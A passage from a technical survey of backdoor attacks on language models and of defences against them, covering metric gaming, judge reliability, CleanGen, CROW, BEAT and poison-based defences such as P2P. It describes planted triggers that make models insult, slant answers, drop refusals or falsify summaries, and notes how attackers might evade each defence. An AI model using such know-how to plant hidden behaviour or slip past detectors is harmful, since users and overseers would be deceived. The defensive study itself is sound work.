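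To raise BERTScore, they searched for strings of symbols that the underlying language model processes much like ordinary sentences. They put more than 512 tokens of these symbols in front of the fragments. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so BERTScore compared only the symbols with the reference, while ROUGE ignored the symbols and counted the words in the fragments. The table compares the better-scoring version with two real summarisers on 11,490 CNN/DailyMail articles.

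| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS, the best summariser compared | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 88.85 |
| Symbols and fragments | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 87.80 |

The nonsense had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. A single full stop scored even higher on BERTScore, averaging about 89.2. Mu and Lim call this a backdoor in BERTScore, although nobody put it there deliberately.

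Any reader would reject these texts at once, and a defended summariser is unlikely to produce anything like the symbols by accident. Broken sentences are a more realistic worry, because a defence that deletes words from the input, or weights from the model, might leave the right vocabulary without the grammar. The restoration could then look successful if measured by ROUGE alone. Automatic grammar checks do not fully solve this problem. On 100 articles, a grammar-correction tool rated the nonsense worst, but a comparison of grammatical relations with the reference rated it above two of the six real summarisers.

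### How well scores and judges track human ratings

Recent evidence doesn't favour one automatic method for checking faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports the output's claims. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its detector, with 8 billion weights, outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3, two much larger OpenAI models, on 12 tasks. On short highlights of hotel descriptions and reviews, however, *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that simple word overlap beat most trained metrics, which had learned from other kinds of text. The best methods' scores correlated with human judgements at up to 0.67. Model judges marked too many errors or too few, depending on the model.

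Accuracy depends heavily on the judge in difficult cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested judges on summaries of articles on which automatic detectors had often disagreed. With the same method, balanced accuracy ranged from 60.8% for a small Llama model to 84.0% for o3-mini, where guessing gives 50%.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared ratings from two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with expert ratings of 320 news summaries. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On consistency with the source, Gemma reached 0.64 and Qwen 0.53. On fluency, both were below zero, at −0.42 and −0.11. Haldar and colleagues suspect that their own instructions caused the poor agreement on fluency, because they told the judges to look for formatting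 problems in summaries that were all in lower case. If a defence changes capitals or punctuation, a judge's score might similarly fall even though readers wouldn't notice a loss of quality.

Simple classifiers trained on the judges' internal states usually agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did. For consistency, the classifiers raised Qwen's agreement with the experts to 0.69 but lowered Gemma's to 0.56. The method needs expert ratings for training, so it can't entirely replace human work.

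People seem to accept a summary when most of it is right, although by the usual definition one unsupported sentence makes it unfaithful. This weakness in human labels matters even more for planted errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models check summaries sentence by sentence and compared the scores with people's verdicts on whole summaries. On two of four benchmarks, the human verdicts matched the average sentence score better than the lowest one for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

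The researchers also looked at summaries that people had called faithful although all five models flagged at least one sentence. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences and found 61 (78%) unsupported. The sample is small, but it suggests that human raters who give one verdict per summary could miss a single planted falsehood. A metric tuned to agree with those verdicts may miss it too. Raters who check one sentence at a time should do better.

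A judge's errors can also differ between the groups that a tester wants to compare. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, studied models that turn lists of facts into sentences, using some true facts and some altered ones. On a five-point scale, the judge Kimi K3 rated sentences from altered facts 0.05 points less faithful. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judging the same outputs, the difference was 0.18. Kimi's ratings agreed much better with people's on examples held back from tuning (0.71 against 0.35, where 1 is perfect). But even Kimi scored sentences higher than people did, by 0.35 points for true facts and 0.16 for altered ones. The gap between those two biases, 0.19 points, is about four times the effect Kimi measured.

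A strange token or an unusual sentence structure in a triggered input might also affect the judge. Human checks of the judge should therefore cover triggered and clean inputs separately, before and after the defence. For captions and summaries, the table pairs a quick-to-compute similarity score with a check against the image or the source.

| Task | Does the target disappear? | Does the correct output return on triggered inputs? | Are clean inputs still handled well? |
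|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | ASR on inputs from the other class, compared with the error floor | 1 − ASR on the same inputs, if the model always gives one of the two labels | Clean accuracy with the defence in place |
| Many classes | ASR based on the attacker's choice of label for each class, compared with the error floor | Share of triggered inputs with the correct label, compared with accuracy on the same inputs without the trigger | Clean accuracy, overall and for each class |
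| Captions | Share of captions with the target, by phrase search or by a judge that has the image | Human or model check of each caption against the image; CIDEr only to detect large changes | CIDEr before and after the defence, plus a sample checked against the images |
| Summaries | Share of summaries with the target, by a rule suited to that target | Sentence-by-sentence check against the source, reporting the worst sentence, plus a check for missing main points | ROUGE or BERTScore before and after the defence, plus the same source check on a sample |

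## Checking and correcting outputs while the model runs

A company that has to use a suspect text generator can run a check with every request. ONION and STRIP are such checks for classifiers. Sun and colleagues, who built the paired test set for translation and dialogue, also proposed two checks that use the generated text.

### Comparing outputs before and after a small change

One of these checks is a perturbation test. The defender runs the model $f$ on an input $x$, makes a small edit to $x$ that should hardly affect its meaning, and runs the model again. If the output's meaning changes a lot, the edit has probably removed a trigger. Similar tests exist for models that caption images.

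Suppose a backdoored translator gives a fixed malicious phrase for "The cf train leaves at noon". Deleting "noon" leaves the phrase in place, but deleting "cf" brings back an ordinary German sentence about a train. Sun and colleagues delete each word $x_i$ in turn and keep the largest change:

$$\text{Score}(x)=\max_i\,\text{Dis}\big(f(x),\,f(x\setminus x_i)\big)$$

No single word carries a syntactic trigger, so for those attacks they paraphrase the whole input once and measure the resulting change. Both versions flag inputs whose score exceeds a threshold tuned on separate data. They define the distance Dis as BERTScore, but BERTScore is higher for more similar texts, so the test needs something like one minus BERTScore.

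The test looks for the opposite sign from STRIP, which flags predictions that survive heavy damage to the input.

The test suits translation, where every good output has roughly the same meaning. Dialogue is a one-to-many task, in which one input has several correct outputs with different meanings. Sun and colleagues trained a dialogue model on film subtitles, and it answered "what 's your name?" with "David" and "what is your name?" with "John". Both answers are fine, but their meanings differ, so the test flags a harmless question.

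In tests against inserted trigger words, the deletion test wrongly flagged 2% of clean inputs on IWSLT, the smaller translation set, but 21% on the dialogue data. ONION wrongly flagged 4% on IWSLT and 3% on dialogue. Since ONION never uses the output, the deletion test's extra false alarms on dialogue must come from comparing outputs, not from anything odd about the data.

Summaries have the same problem, because two good summaries of one article can select different facts. Deletion is also slow on long inputs, since a 400-word article would need 401 summaries.

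The test does much worse on newer chat models. In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried it on backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. They set the threshold to wrongly flag 5% of untriggered inputs. Averaged over the attacks in each group of experiments, deletion caught only 20% to 37% of triggered inputs, and paraphrasing caught 31% to 76%. Some triggers were phrases of several words, so deleting one word may have left enough of the trigger to work. The harmful answer in these attacks also depends on the request, so the test can't check whether a fixed output disappears.

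Paraphrasing doesn't always remove a trigger either. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Paraphrasing the prompt lowered the ASR only slightly. Randomly dropping 10% or more of the prompt's tokens lowered it further, but also reduced a clean model's pass rate on questions to below 70%.

### Predicting the input from the output

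To deal with one-to-many tasks, Sun and colleagues train a second model in the reverse direction. They take clean pairs of inputs and outputs and swap them, so that in dialogue the reverse model reads a reply and predicts the line that came before it. At run time the defender does the following:

1. Generate the output $y$ for the input $x$.
2. Change the input slightly to $x'$ and generate $y'$.
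3. Use the reverse model to compute how probable each input is, given its own output.
4. Divide the difference by the length of the input:

$$\text{Score}(x)=\frac{1}{|x|}\,\big|\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x'\mid y')\big|$$

"David" and "John" are different names, but both are likely answers to a question about a name. Suppose the question has five tokens and its log probability is −6.0 given "David" and −6.5 given "John". The score is the difference divided by the number of tokens, $0.5/5=0.1$. If a trigger word makes the model reply with an insult, the log probability of the six-token input given that insult might be −20. Deleting the trigger restores the answer "David" and a log probability of −6, so the score is $14/6=2.3$.

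The table gives the share of triggered inputs each method caught, followed by the share of clean inputs it flagged by mistake. In the triggerless attack, the attacker poisons the training data with ordinary sentences close in meaning to the targeted inputs, so there is no inserted word or unusual structure to find.

| Attack | Task | Deletion | Paraphrase | ONION | Reverse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
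| Inserted word | Translation (IWSLT) | 97% / 2% | 97% / 4% | 95% / 4% | 98% / 1% |
| Inserted word | Dialogue | 96% / 21% | 93% / 18% | 94% / 3% | 97% / 2% |
| Syntactic | Translation (IWSLT) | 70% / 45% | 92% / 6% | 58% / 47% | 93% / 4% |
| Syntactic | Dialogue | 61% / 34% | 83% / 15% | 58% / 35% | 3% (see below) / 4% |
| Triggerless | Translation (IWSLT) | 52% / 44% | 78% / 23% | 52% / 48% | 88% / 12% |
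| Triggerless | Dialogue | 52% / 45% | 69% / 28% | 51% / 47% | 86% / 17% |

The 3% is probably a misprint for 93%. With the reverse model in place, the dialogue model's outputs scored 0.44 BLEU against the malicious replies, the same as under a synonym attack on which the method caught 93%.

ONION caught 52% of triggerless attacks on IWSLT but also flagged 48% of clean inputs, so it did little better than chance. The reverse model did much better, catching 88%, but its 12% false alarm rate would still be a problem where attacks are rare. If one input in a hundred is an attack, only about 7% of the inputs it flags would be attacks.

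These results are mainly of historical interest now, because the generators were small models trained from scratch and a third of their training examples were poisoned. The reverse model may also be less general than Sun and colleagues suggest. The score is a difference, so it can reveal an attack only if the small change breaks the trigger. If $x'$ still contains a working trigger, both outputs are malicious, both probabilities are low and the score stays small.

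When the trigger is an inserted word, part of the signal may come from the word itself rather than from the output. The reverse model has to predict every token of the input, including "cf", which did not appear in its clean training data. The probability of the input would therefore be low even if the reply were normal.

The insults in the dialogue experiment were also real replies to the same lines in the subtitles, so they fit their inputs. The reverse model may have given low probabilities mainly because its training data contained no replies of that kind. A polite, relevant reply that recommends the attacker's product would probably be harder to catch.

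The method also needs two extra scoring steps after generation for each request, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes this added computation as a drawback.

### Why summaries are hard to reverse

Sun and colleagues tested translation and dialogue but not summarisation. A reverse model can predict most of a source text from its translation because the translation keeps nearly everything, but a summary leaves most of the source out.

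Suppose a one-sentence summary helps to predict 20 of an article's 400 tokens, raising the log probability of each by 2. If the backdoor replaces the summary with an unrelated sentence, the article's log probability falls by 40. The score averages this drop over all 400 tokens, so it is only 0.1. If a bad translation lowered the log probability of every token in a 20-token sentence by 2, the score would be 2.

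The test might still catch an unrelated target, such as the medical passage in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. It would be less likely to catch a summary that is merely too favourable, because that summary still names the people and events in the article. A false figure affects the prediction of only a few tokens, whereas paraphrasing the article changes hundreds of its words. The changes in probability caused by paraphrasing could easily hide the backdoor's effect.

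A good summary should follow from its article, but not the reverse, so checking whether the source supports each summary sentence, as AlignScore does, seems more suitable.

### CleanGen: comparing the probability of each token

CleanGen (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) corrects a model's output while the model is writing it. Li and colleagues observed that a triggered model gives the attacker's words a very high probability, while a model without the same backdoor gives them a low one. The defender therefore runs a second, reference model alongside the suspect one. The reference model can be less capable, but it must split text into the same tokens. Li and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a public Llama model on 2,000 examples.

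The suspect model first writes four tokens. The reference model then reads them all at once and computes its own probability for each. For the token $x_t$, CleanGen computes the ratio

$$s_t=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

If the suspect model gives a token at least 20 times the probability that the reference model does, CleanGen deletes that token and everything after it. The reference model supplies a replacement, and the suspect model continues from there. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so CleanGen replaces a token only if the reference model gave it a probability of 5% or less.

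For example, a backdoored model might give "stupid" a probability of 98% where the reference model gives it 0.1%. The ratio is 980, so CleanGen replaces the word. If the two models give an ordinary word 90% and 30%, the ratio is 3 and CleanGen keeps it.

The defender can choose how many tokens $k$ the suspect model writes before each check. A small $k$ means many checks, and a large $k$ means throwing away more text after a replacement. If CleanGen replaces each token with probability $q$, the time per token compared with undefended generation is about

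$$\frac{(k+1)\,q}{1-(1-q)^k}$$

The numerator counts $k$ runs of the suspect model and one of the reference model, assuming each run takes the same time. With Li and colleagues' estimate of $q=0.089$, the fraction is 2.0 for $k=1$, 1.43 for $k=4$ and 2.2 for $k=20$. Their measured ratios were somewhat lower (1.85, 1.30 and 1.93), but $k=4$ was again the fastest. At that setting, CleanGen makes generation about 30% slower on average, and the reference model also has to fit in memory.

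Li and colleagues tested five attacks. Two use virtual prompt injection (VPI), in which the attacker has a capable model answer questions under a hidden instruction, such as one to describe a politician negatively. The attacker then trains the victim model on those answers, leaving out the instruction.

| Attack | Target | ASR without CleanGen | ASR with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPI, sentiment steering | A slanted answer about a topic | 35% | 2% |
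| VPI, code injection | An extra line in generated code | 45% | 0% |
| AutoPoison | A favoured consumer brand | 20% | 0% |
| Chat backdoor, one turn | Harmful content | 77% | 3% |
| Chat backdoor, several turns | Harmful content | 65% | 2% |

On MT-bench, where a model judge scores answers for helpfulness out of 10, no model's score fell by more than 0.04 points. On ordinary requests, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens.

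These were general-purpose assistants, for which a similar reference model is easy to find. A specialised model is harder to protect, because its expertise can raise the ratio just as a backdoor does. A summariser trained on a company's internal reports might give a new product's name a probability of 90% where a public model gives it 1%, and CleanGen would replace the name. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that CleanGen reduced the success rates of three attacks on Llama 2 from between 90% and 99.6% to zero, but limits the result to cases with a trusted reference model suited to the task.

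The defence can still work if the reference model also has a backdoor, as long as it is a different one. Li and colleagues tried all six pairings of three backdoored models, and at most 5% of attacks succeeded. If both models have the same backdoor, they might give the malicious token probabilities of 98% and 95%. The ratio is then only 1.03, so the defence keeps the token. The defence assumes this doesn't happen, and a defender has no simple way to check. Even two models from different publishers could have learned from the same poisoned public dataset.

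CleanGen also has trouble with attacks meant to make the model refuse. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) compared CleanGen with its own defence on Llama-2-7B. CleanGen stopped every attack meant to produce an insult, but between 11% and 67% of the attacks meant to produce a standard refusal still succeeded.

The likely reason is that a safety-trained reference model also refuses quite often. If it gives the opening "I'm" a probability of 6%, the ratio can't reach 20. Once "I'm sorry, but" has been generated, both models are likely to continue with the rest of the refusal.

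In principle, an attacker could also spread a target over many mild word choices. If a model is three times as likely as the reference model to choose each of ten unfavourable words, CleanGen replaces none of them, even though the model is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times as likely as the reference model to produce the whole sequence.

### CROW: making the layers change less

CROW needs no reference model. It changes the suspect model's weights once, before use, and adds no computation to each request. Min and colleagues found that an ordinary input changes gradually as it passes through a language model's layers, while a trigger in a backdoored model causes abrupt changes, mostly in the early and middle layers.

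Let $H_t^{(l)}$ be the list of numbers that layer $l$ produces for token $t$. For a text of $T$ tokens, CROW measures the change at each layer as

$$L^{(l)}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

and averages over the layers to get $L_{\text{cons}}$. The defender doesn't know the trigger and has only clean texts, so CROW imitates a trigger. It shifts the numbers that represent the input slightly, in the direction that increases $L_{\text{cons}}$ most. It then fine-tunes the model to minimise

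$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{LM}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token and $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$ is the average change for the shifted input.

The method aims to stop small disturbances from growing as they pass through the model's layers. Over 32 layers, a disturbance that grew by 20% per layer would end up about 340 times as large, while one that grew by 1% per layer would end up only 37% larger. The artificial shift matters most for refusals. Without it, one refusal attack still succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 20% under the full method.

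Fine-tuning took 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one processor. For five attacks meant to make Llama-2-7B produce an insult, the average success rate fell from 33% to 0.5%. When the target was a refusal, success rates of 55% to 99% fell to between 0.5% and 20%. On a code model, the success rate for inserting an extra line fell from 63% to 0.9%.

Min and colleagues call the insult attack "sentiment steering", but in their examples the model outputs a fixed phrase, "You are stupid!", and then gives an otherwise fairly normal answer. Their result therefore covers the insertion of a fixed phrase rather than a change in the sentiment of the whole answer.

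Choosing $\alpha$ is also difficult. Min and colleagues used 5.5 for insults and code and 11 for refusals, and raising $\alpha$ by 1 lowered the remaining 20% to below 3%. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's target can't choose $\alpha$ this way.

The penalty also leaves quality somewhat lower than plain fine-tuning does. CROW raised the average MT-bench score of the Llama-2-7B models with the insult backdoor from 2.5 to 3.8, but plain fine-tuning on the same 100 examples raised it to 5.3. This may be because layers that barely change their input can't do much computation.

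### Tests on a planted bias

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested both defences against backdoors that slant the whole answer, a kind of target that Min and colleagues' main experiments left out. They assumed that the attacker builds the model and can therefore poison any share of the training data, and they tested shares of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%.

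The model was Llama-2-7B-chat, and the topics were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. Three attacks used the topic itself as the trigger: VPI, ordinary fine-tuning on biased answers, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the biased answer over the normal one. CBA and EmbedX used trigger words instead. The biased answer stood alone in the training data in half of the experiments, and followed a normal answer in the other half to make the two harder to separate.

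GPT-5-nano scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and Das and colleagues divided the scores by 10. The clean model scored 0.13. The table gives average scores for the negative backdoors, first when the biased answer appears alone and then when it follows a normal answer. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, where the clean model scored 0.46.

| Attack | Negativity, no defence | After CROW | With CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
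|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | 0.37 / 0.48 | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.40 / 0.33 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.32 / 0.32 |
| Preference training | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 0.29 |
| CBA (trigger words) | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| EmbedX (trigger words) | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.38 / 0.38 |

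CleanGen brought every attack back to about the clean model's level. CROW hardly changed the average for VPI, but its effect varied widely between topics. With 5% poisoning and the biased answer placed after a normal one, CROW reduced negativity about abortion from 0.52 to 0.15, but with 100% poisoning, it raised negativity about Biden from 0.45 to 0.67.

CROW can reduce a strong bias. Ordinary fine-tuning on only biased answers about OpenAI gave a negativity of 0.58, higher than VPI reached on any topic, and CROW lowered it to 0.10. Llama itself produced the fine-tuning data, whereas GPT-4 wrote VPI's. Something about VPI's data or the way VPI trains on it seems to make the bias harder to remove, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

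Min and colleagues got a very different result in a smaller experiment on the same topic. With a VPI attack that made a model negative about Biden, CROW cut the success rate from 38% to 0.6%. Their lower poisoning rate of 1% can't easily explain the whole gap, because negativity about Biden in Das and colleagues' study fell only from 0.45 to 0.40 at a 5% poisoning rate. The studies also used different measures, and a success rate can fall to almost zero while some negativity remains.

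CROW severely reduced MMLU accuracy. Guessing gives 0.25, so the clean model was 21 points above chance, but after CROW the models were only 4 to 15 points above it. For preference training, part of the loss came from the attack, which had already lowered accuracy to between 0.36 and 0.39. VPI had left accuracy at 0.46, the same as the clean model, so the whole loss there came from CROW.

With CleanGen, every individual MMLU score was between 0.44 and 0.48. Das and colleagues report averages of about 0.24 for fine-tuning and preference training, which are inconsistent with those scores.

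CleanGen had the best possible conditions in this test because its reference was the original clean model. A defender who had that model could use it instead, unless the suspect model had useful skills that the original lacked. Li and colleagues' results are better evidence for realistic conditions, since their reference models were separate. But the slant was only one of their five attack targets, and that attack succeeded only 35% of the time before the defence was applied.

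Neither study confirmed the worry about many mild word choices. Perhaps a slanted answer depends on a few strongly favoured words near the start, and replacing them changes the rest. An attacker who knew about CleanGen could try to train a model whose slanted answers don't depend on such words.

GPT-5-nano rated the general negativity of each answer without seeing the question or the topic. A sober answer about a grim subject could therefore be rated more negative than a cheerful answer with one unfair remark about Biden. The study also provides little evidence about positive slants, which matter for advertising and propaganda. The clean model was already so positive that the best attack lowered negativity only from 0.13 to 0.10, so the defences had almost nothing to remove.

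### BEAT: adding the input to a fixed probe

CleanGen needs token probabilities and CROW needs the weights, but a customer of an online service may have neither. Yi and colleagues designed BEAT for such customers. It defends against one kind of backdoor, which makes a model carry out harmful requests that it would normally refuse. A successful attack produces different content for each request, but the normal behaviour is easy to recognise because refusals look much the same.

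BEAT uses a harmful request as a probe. Before checking any user input, the defender sends the probe to the model ten times and keeps the first ten words of each answer. When an input arrives, the defender appends it to the probe and collects ten more answers. If the input contains the trigger, the model stops refusing the probe.

To compare the two sets, a small language model turns each answer into a vector. BEAT then matches the old answers $Y_i$ with the new answers $Y'_j$ one to one, in the way that makes the average distance smallest:

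$$D=\min_{\pi}\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}d\big(Y_i,\,Y'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

Here $K$ is 10, $d$ is the cosine distance between vectors and $\pi$ is the matching. Two sets of refusals give a distance near zero. BEAT flags the input if the distance exceeds a threshold. Longer samples made the results worse, because a model can give different reasons for the same refusal.

A good probe is a request that the model always refuses. Yi and colleagues considered ten harmful requests and picked the one with the most consistent answers. A harmless question wouldn't work because a model with this backdoor answers it normally with or without the trigger.

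BEAT was tested on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and on five backdoored Llama-2 models from a public competition. Its average AUROC was 99.6%. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random untriggered one, so guessing gives 50%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, BEAT detected every triggered input.

A syntactic trigger lowered BEAT's AUROC to 93.7%, probably because attaching the input to other text disturbs the sentence structure that forms the trigger. Using three probes instead of one raised the AUROC to 96.5%. The deletion test scored 44.6% on the same attack. An attacker might also train a backdoor that works only when the trigger comes at the very start of a prompt, where BEAT never puts it.

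BEAT can't detect a backdoor that makes a model refuse, because the model already refuses the probe. For that case, the defender could instead use a harmless probe that the model always answers. Adapting the method to summaries looks harder. The defender could use an article with a known summary as the probe, but attaching a second article would change the summary even without a trigger.

### Which targets each defence can stop

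The table combines test results with predictions based on how each defence works. "Untested" means that none of these studies provides direct evidence for the prediction.

| Target | Output change or reverse model | CleanGen | CROW | BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence unrelated to the input | Good in translation, if the change removes the trigger | Good, since the reference rarely writes it | Probably good, judging by fixed phrases | No effect on the probe |
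| Standard refusal | Untested | Unreliable, since the reference may refuse too | Good in most tests, with a suitable $\alpha$ | Can't detect it |
| Phrase in a normal text | Weak, since most of the output stays the same (untested) | Good for brands and code | Good for insults and code | No effect on the probe |
| Slant across the whole text | Weak, since the topic stays the same (untested) | Good, best with the clean original as reference | Depends on the attack | No effect on the probe |
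| False statement about the input | Weak, since only a few words change (untested) | Possible (untested) | Untested | No effect on the probe |
| Harmful answer instead of a refusal | Poor for output change; reverse model untested | Good | Untested on backdoors | Very good |

CleanGen may be the most promising of these defences against false statements in summaries, because the reference model is given the same article as the suspect model. If the loss in the accounts is £3 million and the backdoor changes it to £8 million, a competent reference model should give "8" a very low probability. CleanGen would then replace the figure without any information about the trigger. But it would miss a false statement that is also likely under the reference model. It also can't restore an omitted fact if the reference model could easily have written the remaining sentences.

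## Defences that plant a harmless backdoor

A defender who controls the training can plant their own trigger, as an attacker would, then add it to every input and rely on it to override any trigger hidden in the training data.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024) presents a version of this idea called PDB. According to the paper, most earlier training-time defences look for suspicious examples and remove them. In PDB, the defender instead chooses a trigger and a reversible rule that turns each label into a different one, then applies both to some of the training examples. When the model is in use, the defender adds the trigger to every input and reverses the rule on every answer.

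Suppose the rule changes each AG's News topic to the next in the order world, sports, business, technology, and changes technology back to world. The model should answer "technology" for a business item with the defender's trigger, and the defender converts that back to "business". The item might also contain "cf", which the attacker has tied to "world". If the defender's trigger overrides "cf", the result is still "business". If "cf" overrides the defender's trigger, the model answers "world" and the defender converts that to "technology", which is wrong but isn't the label the attacker chose.

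A low attack success rate (ASR) therefore comes partly from the rule itself. Even if "cf" prevailed every time, the measured ASR would be zero, although only the technology items would get their correct label. With two labels, the rule can only swap them, so a triggered positive review comes out as "negative" whichever trigger prevails, and the defender correctly reads it as "positive".

This label map doesn't work for generated text, because summaries don't come in a fixed list where each one can be swapped for the next. A reversible rule for text, such as writing the words backwards, is possible in principle, but the model would have to learn to summarise well in that form.

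*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested PDB on three chat models that classified SST-2 film reviews. In the paper's worked example, the attacker's trigger makes the answer begin with "Aha". Averaged over three kinds of trigger, PDB lowered the ASR from 95% to 18% on Llama-3, from 96% to 40% on Mistral and from 99% to 39% on Qwen-2.5. On Mistral, a paragraph-long trigger still worked every time. Swapping labels can't remove an added word, which may be why PDB did much worse here than the two-label argument suggests.

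### Poison-to-Poison (P2P)

P2P, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2025, keeps the defender's trigger but replaces the label map with one that has a counterpart for generated text. The defender has a training set that may be poisoned and does the following:

1. Choose a subset of the training examples, between 20% and 30% in the experiments.
2. Copy each chosen example and add a harmless prompt $p$ to its input.
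3. If the task has $n$ labels numbered from 0, change the copy's label from $i$ to the new label $i+n$. If the task is to generate text, put $p$ in front of the correct text instead.
4. Fine-tune the model on the original data and the altered copies together.
5. Add $p$ to every input when the model is in use, and read the answer $i+n$ as $i$.

For an input $x$, the altered copy is

$$x'=p+x,\qquad y'=\begin{cases} i+n & \text{for a label } i\\ [\,p;\,y\,] & \text{for a text } y\end{cases}$$

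where $[\,p;\,y\,]$ means $p$ followed by $y$.

In AG's News, the labels are 0 for world, 1 for sports, 2 for business and 3 for technology, so the new labels are 4 to 7. A report on an airline's profits has the label 2. Its copy starts with a prompt such as "The topic of this item is" and has the label 6. The attacker's examples, about 2% of the data, train the model to output 0 when "mn" appears. Once the model is in use, the defender adds the prompt to an incoming business item that contains "mn". P2P succeeds if the model outputs 6, which the defender reads as business. The prompt has an advantage over "mn" because it appears in at least ten times as many training examples.

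In a summarisation task, suppose a radiologist's report describes a small nodule in the right lung and advises another scan in three months. The correct summary is "Nodule in right lung, repeat scan in three months". If the prompt is "Checked summary:", the altered copy puts those two words before both the report and the summary. A backdoored model might summarise a report containing the trigger as "no special concern needed". With P2P, it should write "Checked summary: Nodule in right lung, repeat scan in three months", and the defender can delete the first two words.

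The prefix may work because the false summaries in the poisoned examples start with the first word of the output, while the summaries that follow "Checked summary:" in training are mostly correct. If so, it should work well against a fixed sentence and less well against a slant that runs through the whole text, but the P2P experiments don't include a slant.

### P2P's results and the error floor

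The table shows results for an attack that inserts rare characters into the text. In Hateful Memes, a model must decide whether an image and its caption are hateful when combined. The trigger was only in the text. Ape210K contains maths word problems, and the attacker's target was the answer "0.1". CRRsum contains Chinese radiology reports and their summaries. The error floors are based on the accuracy with P2P in place and assume that mistakes are evenly spread.

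| Task | Model | ASR without P2P | ASR with P2P | Error floor | Quality without P2P | Quality with P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 2 classes | Qwen-3 | 99.78% | 6.03% | 4.3% | 94.56% accuracy | 95.72% accuracy |
| AG's News, 4 classes | Qwen-3 | 97.07% | 1.47% | 3.2% | 91.80% accuracy | 90.50% accuracy |
| Yahoo! Answers, 10 classes | Qwen-3 | 94.03% | 3.24% | 3.3% | 70.45% accuracy | 70.45% accuracy |
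| Hateful Memes, 2 classes | Qwen2.5-VL | 99.02% | 14.50% | 20.6% | 80.50% accuracy | 79.40% accuracy |
| Ape210K arithmetic | Qwen-3 | 93.71% | 0.8% | Near zero | 76.69% accuracy | 76.01% accuracy |
| Ape210K arithmetic | DeepSeek-R1 | 93.14% | 0% | Near zero | 73.45% accuracy | 71.51% accuracy |
| CRRsum summaries | Qwen-3 | 95.6% | 0.2% | Not measured | 53.24 ROUGE-1 | 53.20 ROUGE-1 |
| CRRsum summaries | DeepSeek-R1 | 91.4% | 1.2% | Not measured | 54.81 ROUGE-1 | 52.87 ROUGE-1 |

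The meme result is below its estimated error floor of 20.6%, though it looks like the weakest of the eight. The true floor may be lower, because the model probably makes fewer mistakes on one class than on the other. The other four attacks on memes left between 7.65% and 19.38%, also below their floors.

On Yahoo! Answers, P2P reached the floor against only one of four attacks. The two attacks that combined several triggers still had success rates of 6.88% and 7.67%, about twice the floor, and in one of these cases accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many triggered questions got their correct label.

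P2P did far better than the older defences on the tasks where the researchers compared them. Across six attacks and two models, it left an ASR of at most 2% on AG's News and at most 13.8% on SST-2. Its worst result was 19.7% on CR, a two-class set of customer reviews, where the floor was 7.5%. In the arithmetic tests, an ordinary wrong answer is very unlikely to be exactly "0.1", so the near-zero rates are strong evidence that the model no longer gives the target answer. They don't show that it now answers problems with the trigger correctly, because the accuracy figures come from problems without the trigger.

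The extra training also adds overhead to each request, since every input needs the prompt. Accuracy drops if the subset is too small, and training on the altered copies alone lowered it by 8.5 points on AG's News.

### Gaps in the argument for P2P

Zhao and colleagues offer a proof that the ASR tends to zero as training continues. They write it as

$$\text{ASR}=\alpha\,\epsilon+(1-\alpha)\,\beta$$

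where $\alpha$ is the probability that the model answers with a new label, $\epsilon$ is the probability that such an answer is the attacker's target, and $\beta$ is the same probability for an old label. Training pushes $\alpha$ towards 1, and they assume that $\epsilon$ goes to zero.

But the defender reads every new label as an old one. In the AG's News example, the attacker's target is world, and the defender reads both 0 and 4 as world. If "mn" makes the model answer 4 for 60% of triggered items, then $\alpha$ is 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.6 and the ASR is 60%. Moving the answer into the new labels is therefore not enough unless training also fails to connect "mn" with label 4, which is what the proof was supposed to establish. Ordinary mistakes also keep $\epsilon$ above zero. A companion proof about accuracy shows only that some function with the new labels could be as accurate as the best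 one with the old labels, not that fine-tuning will find it.

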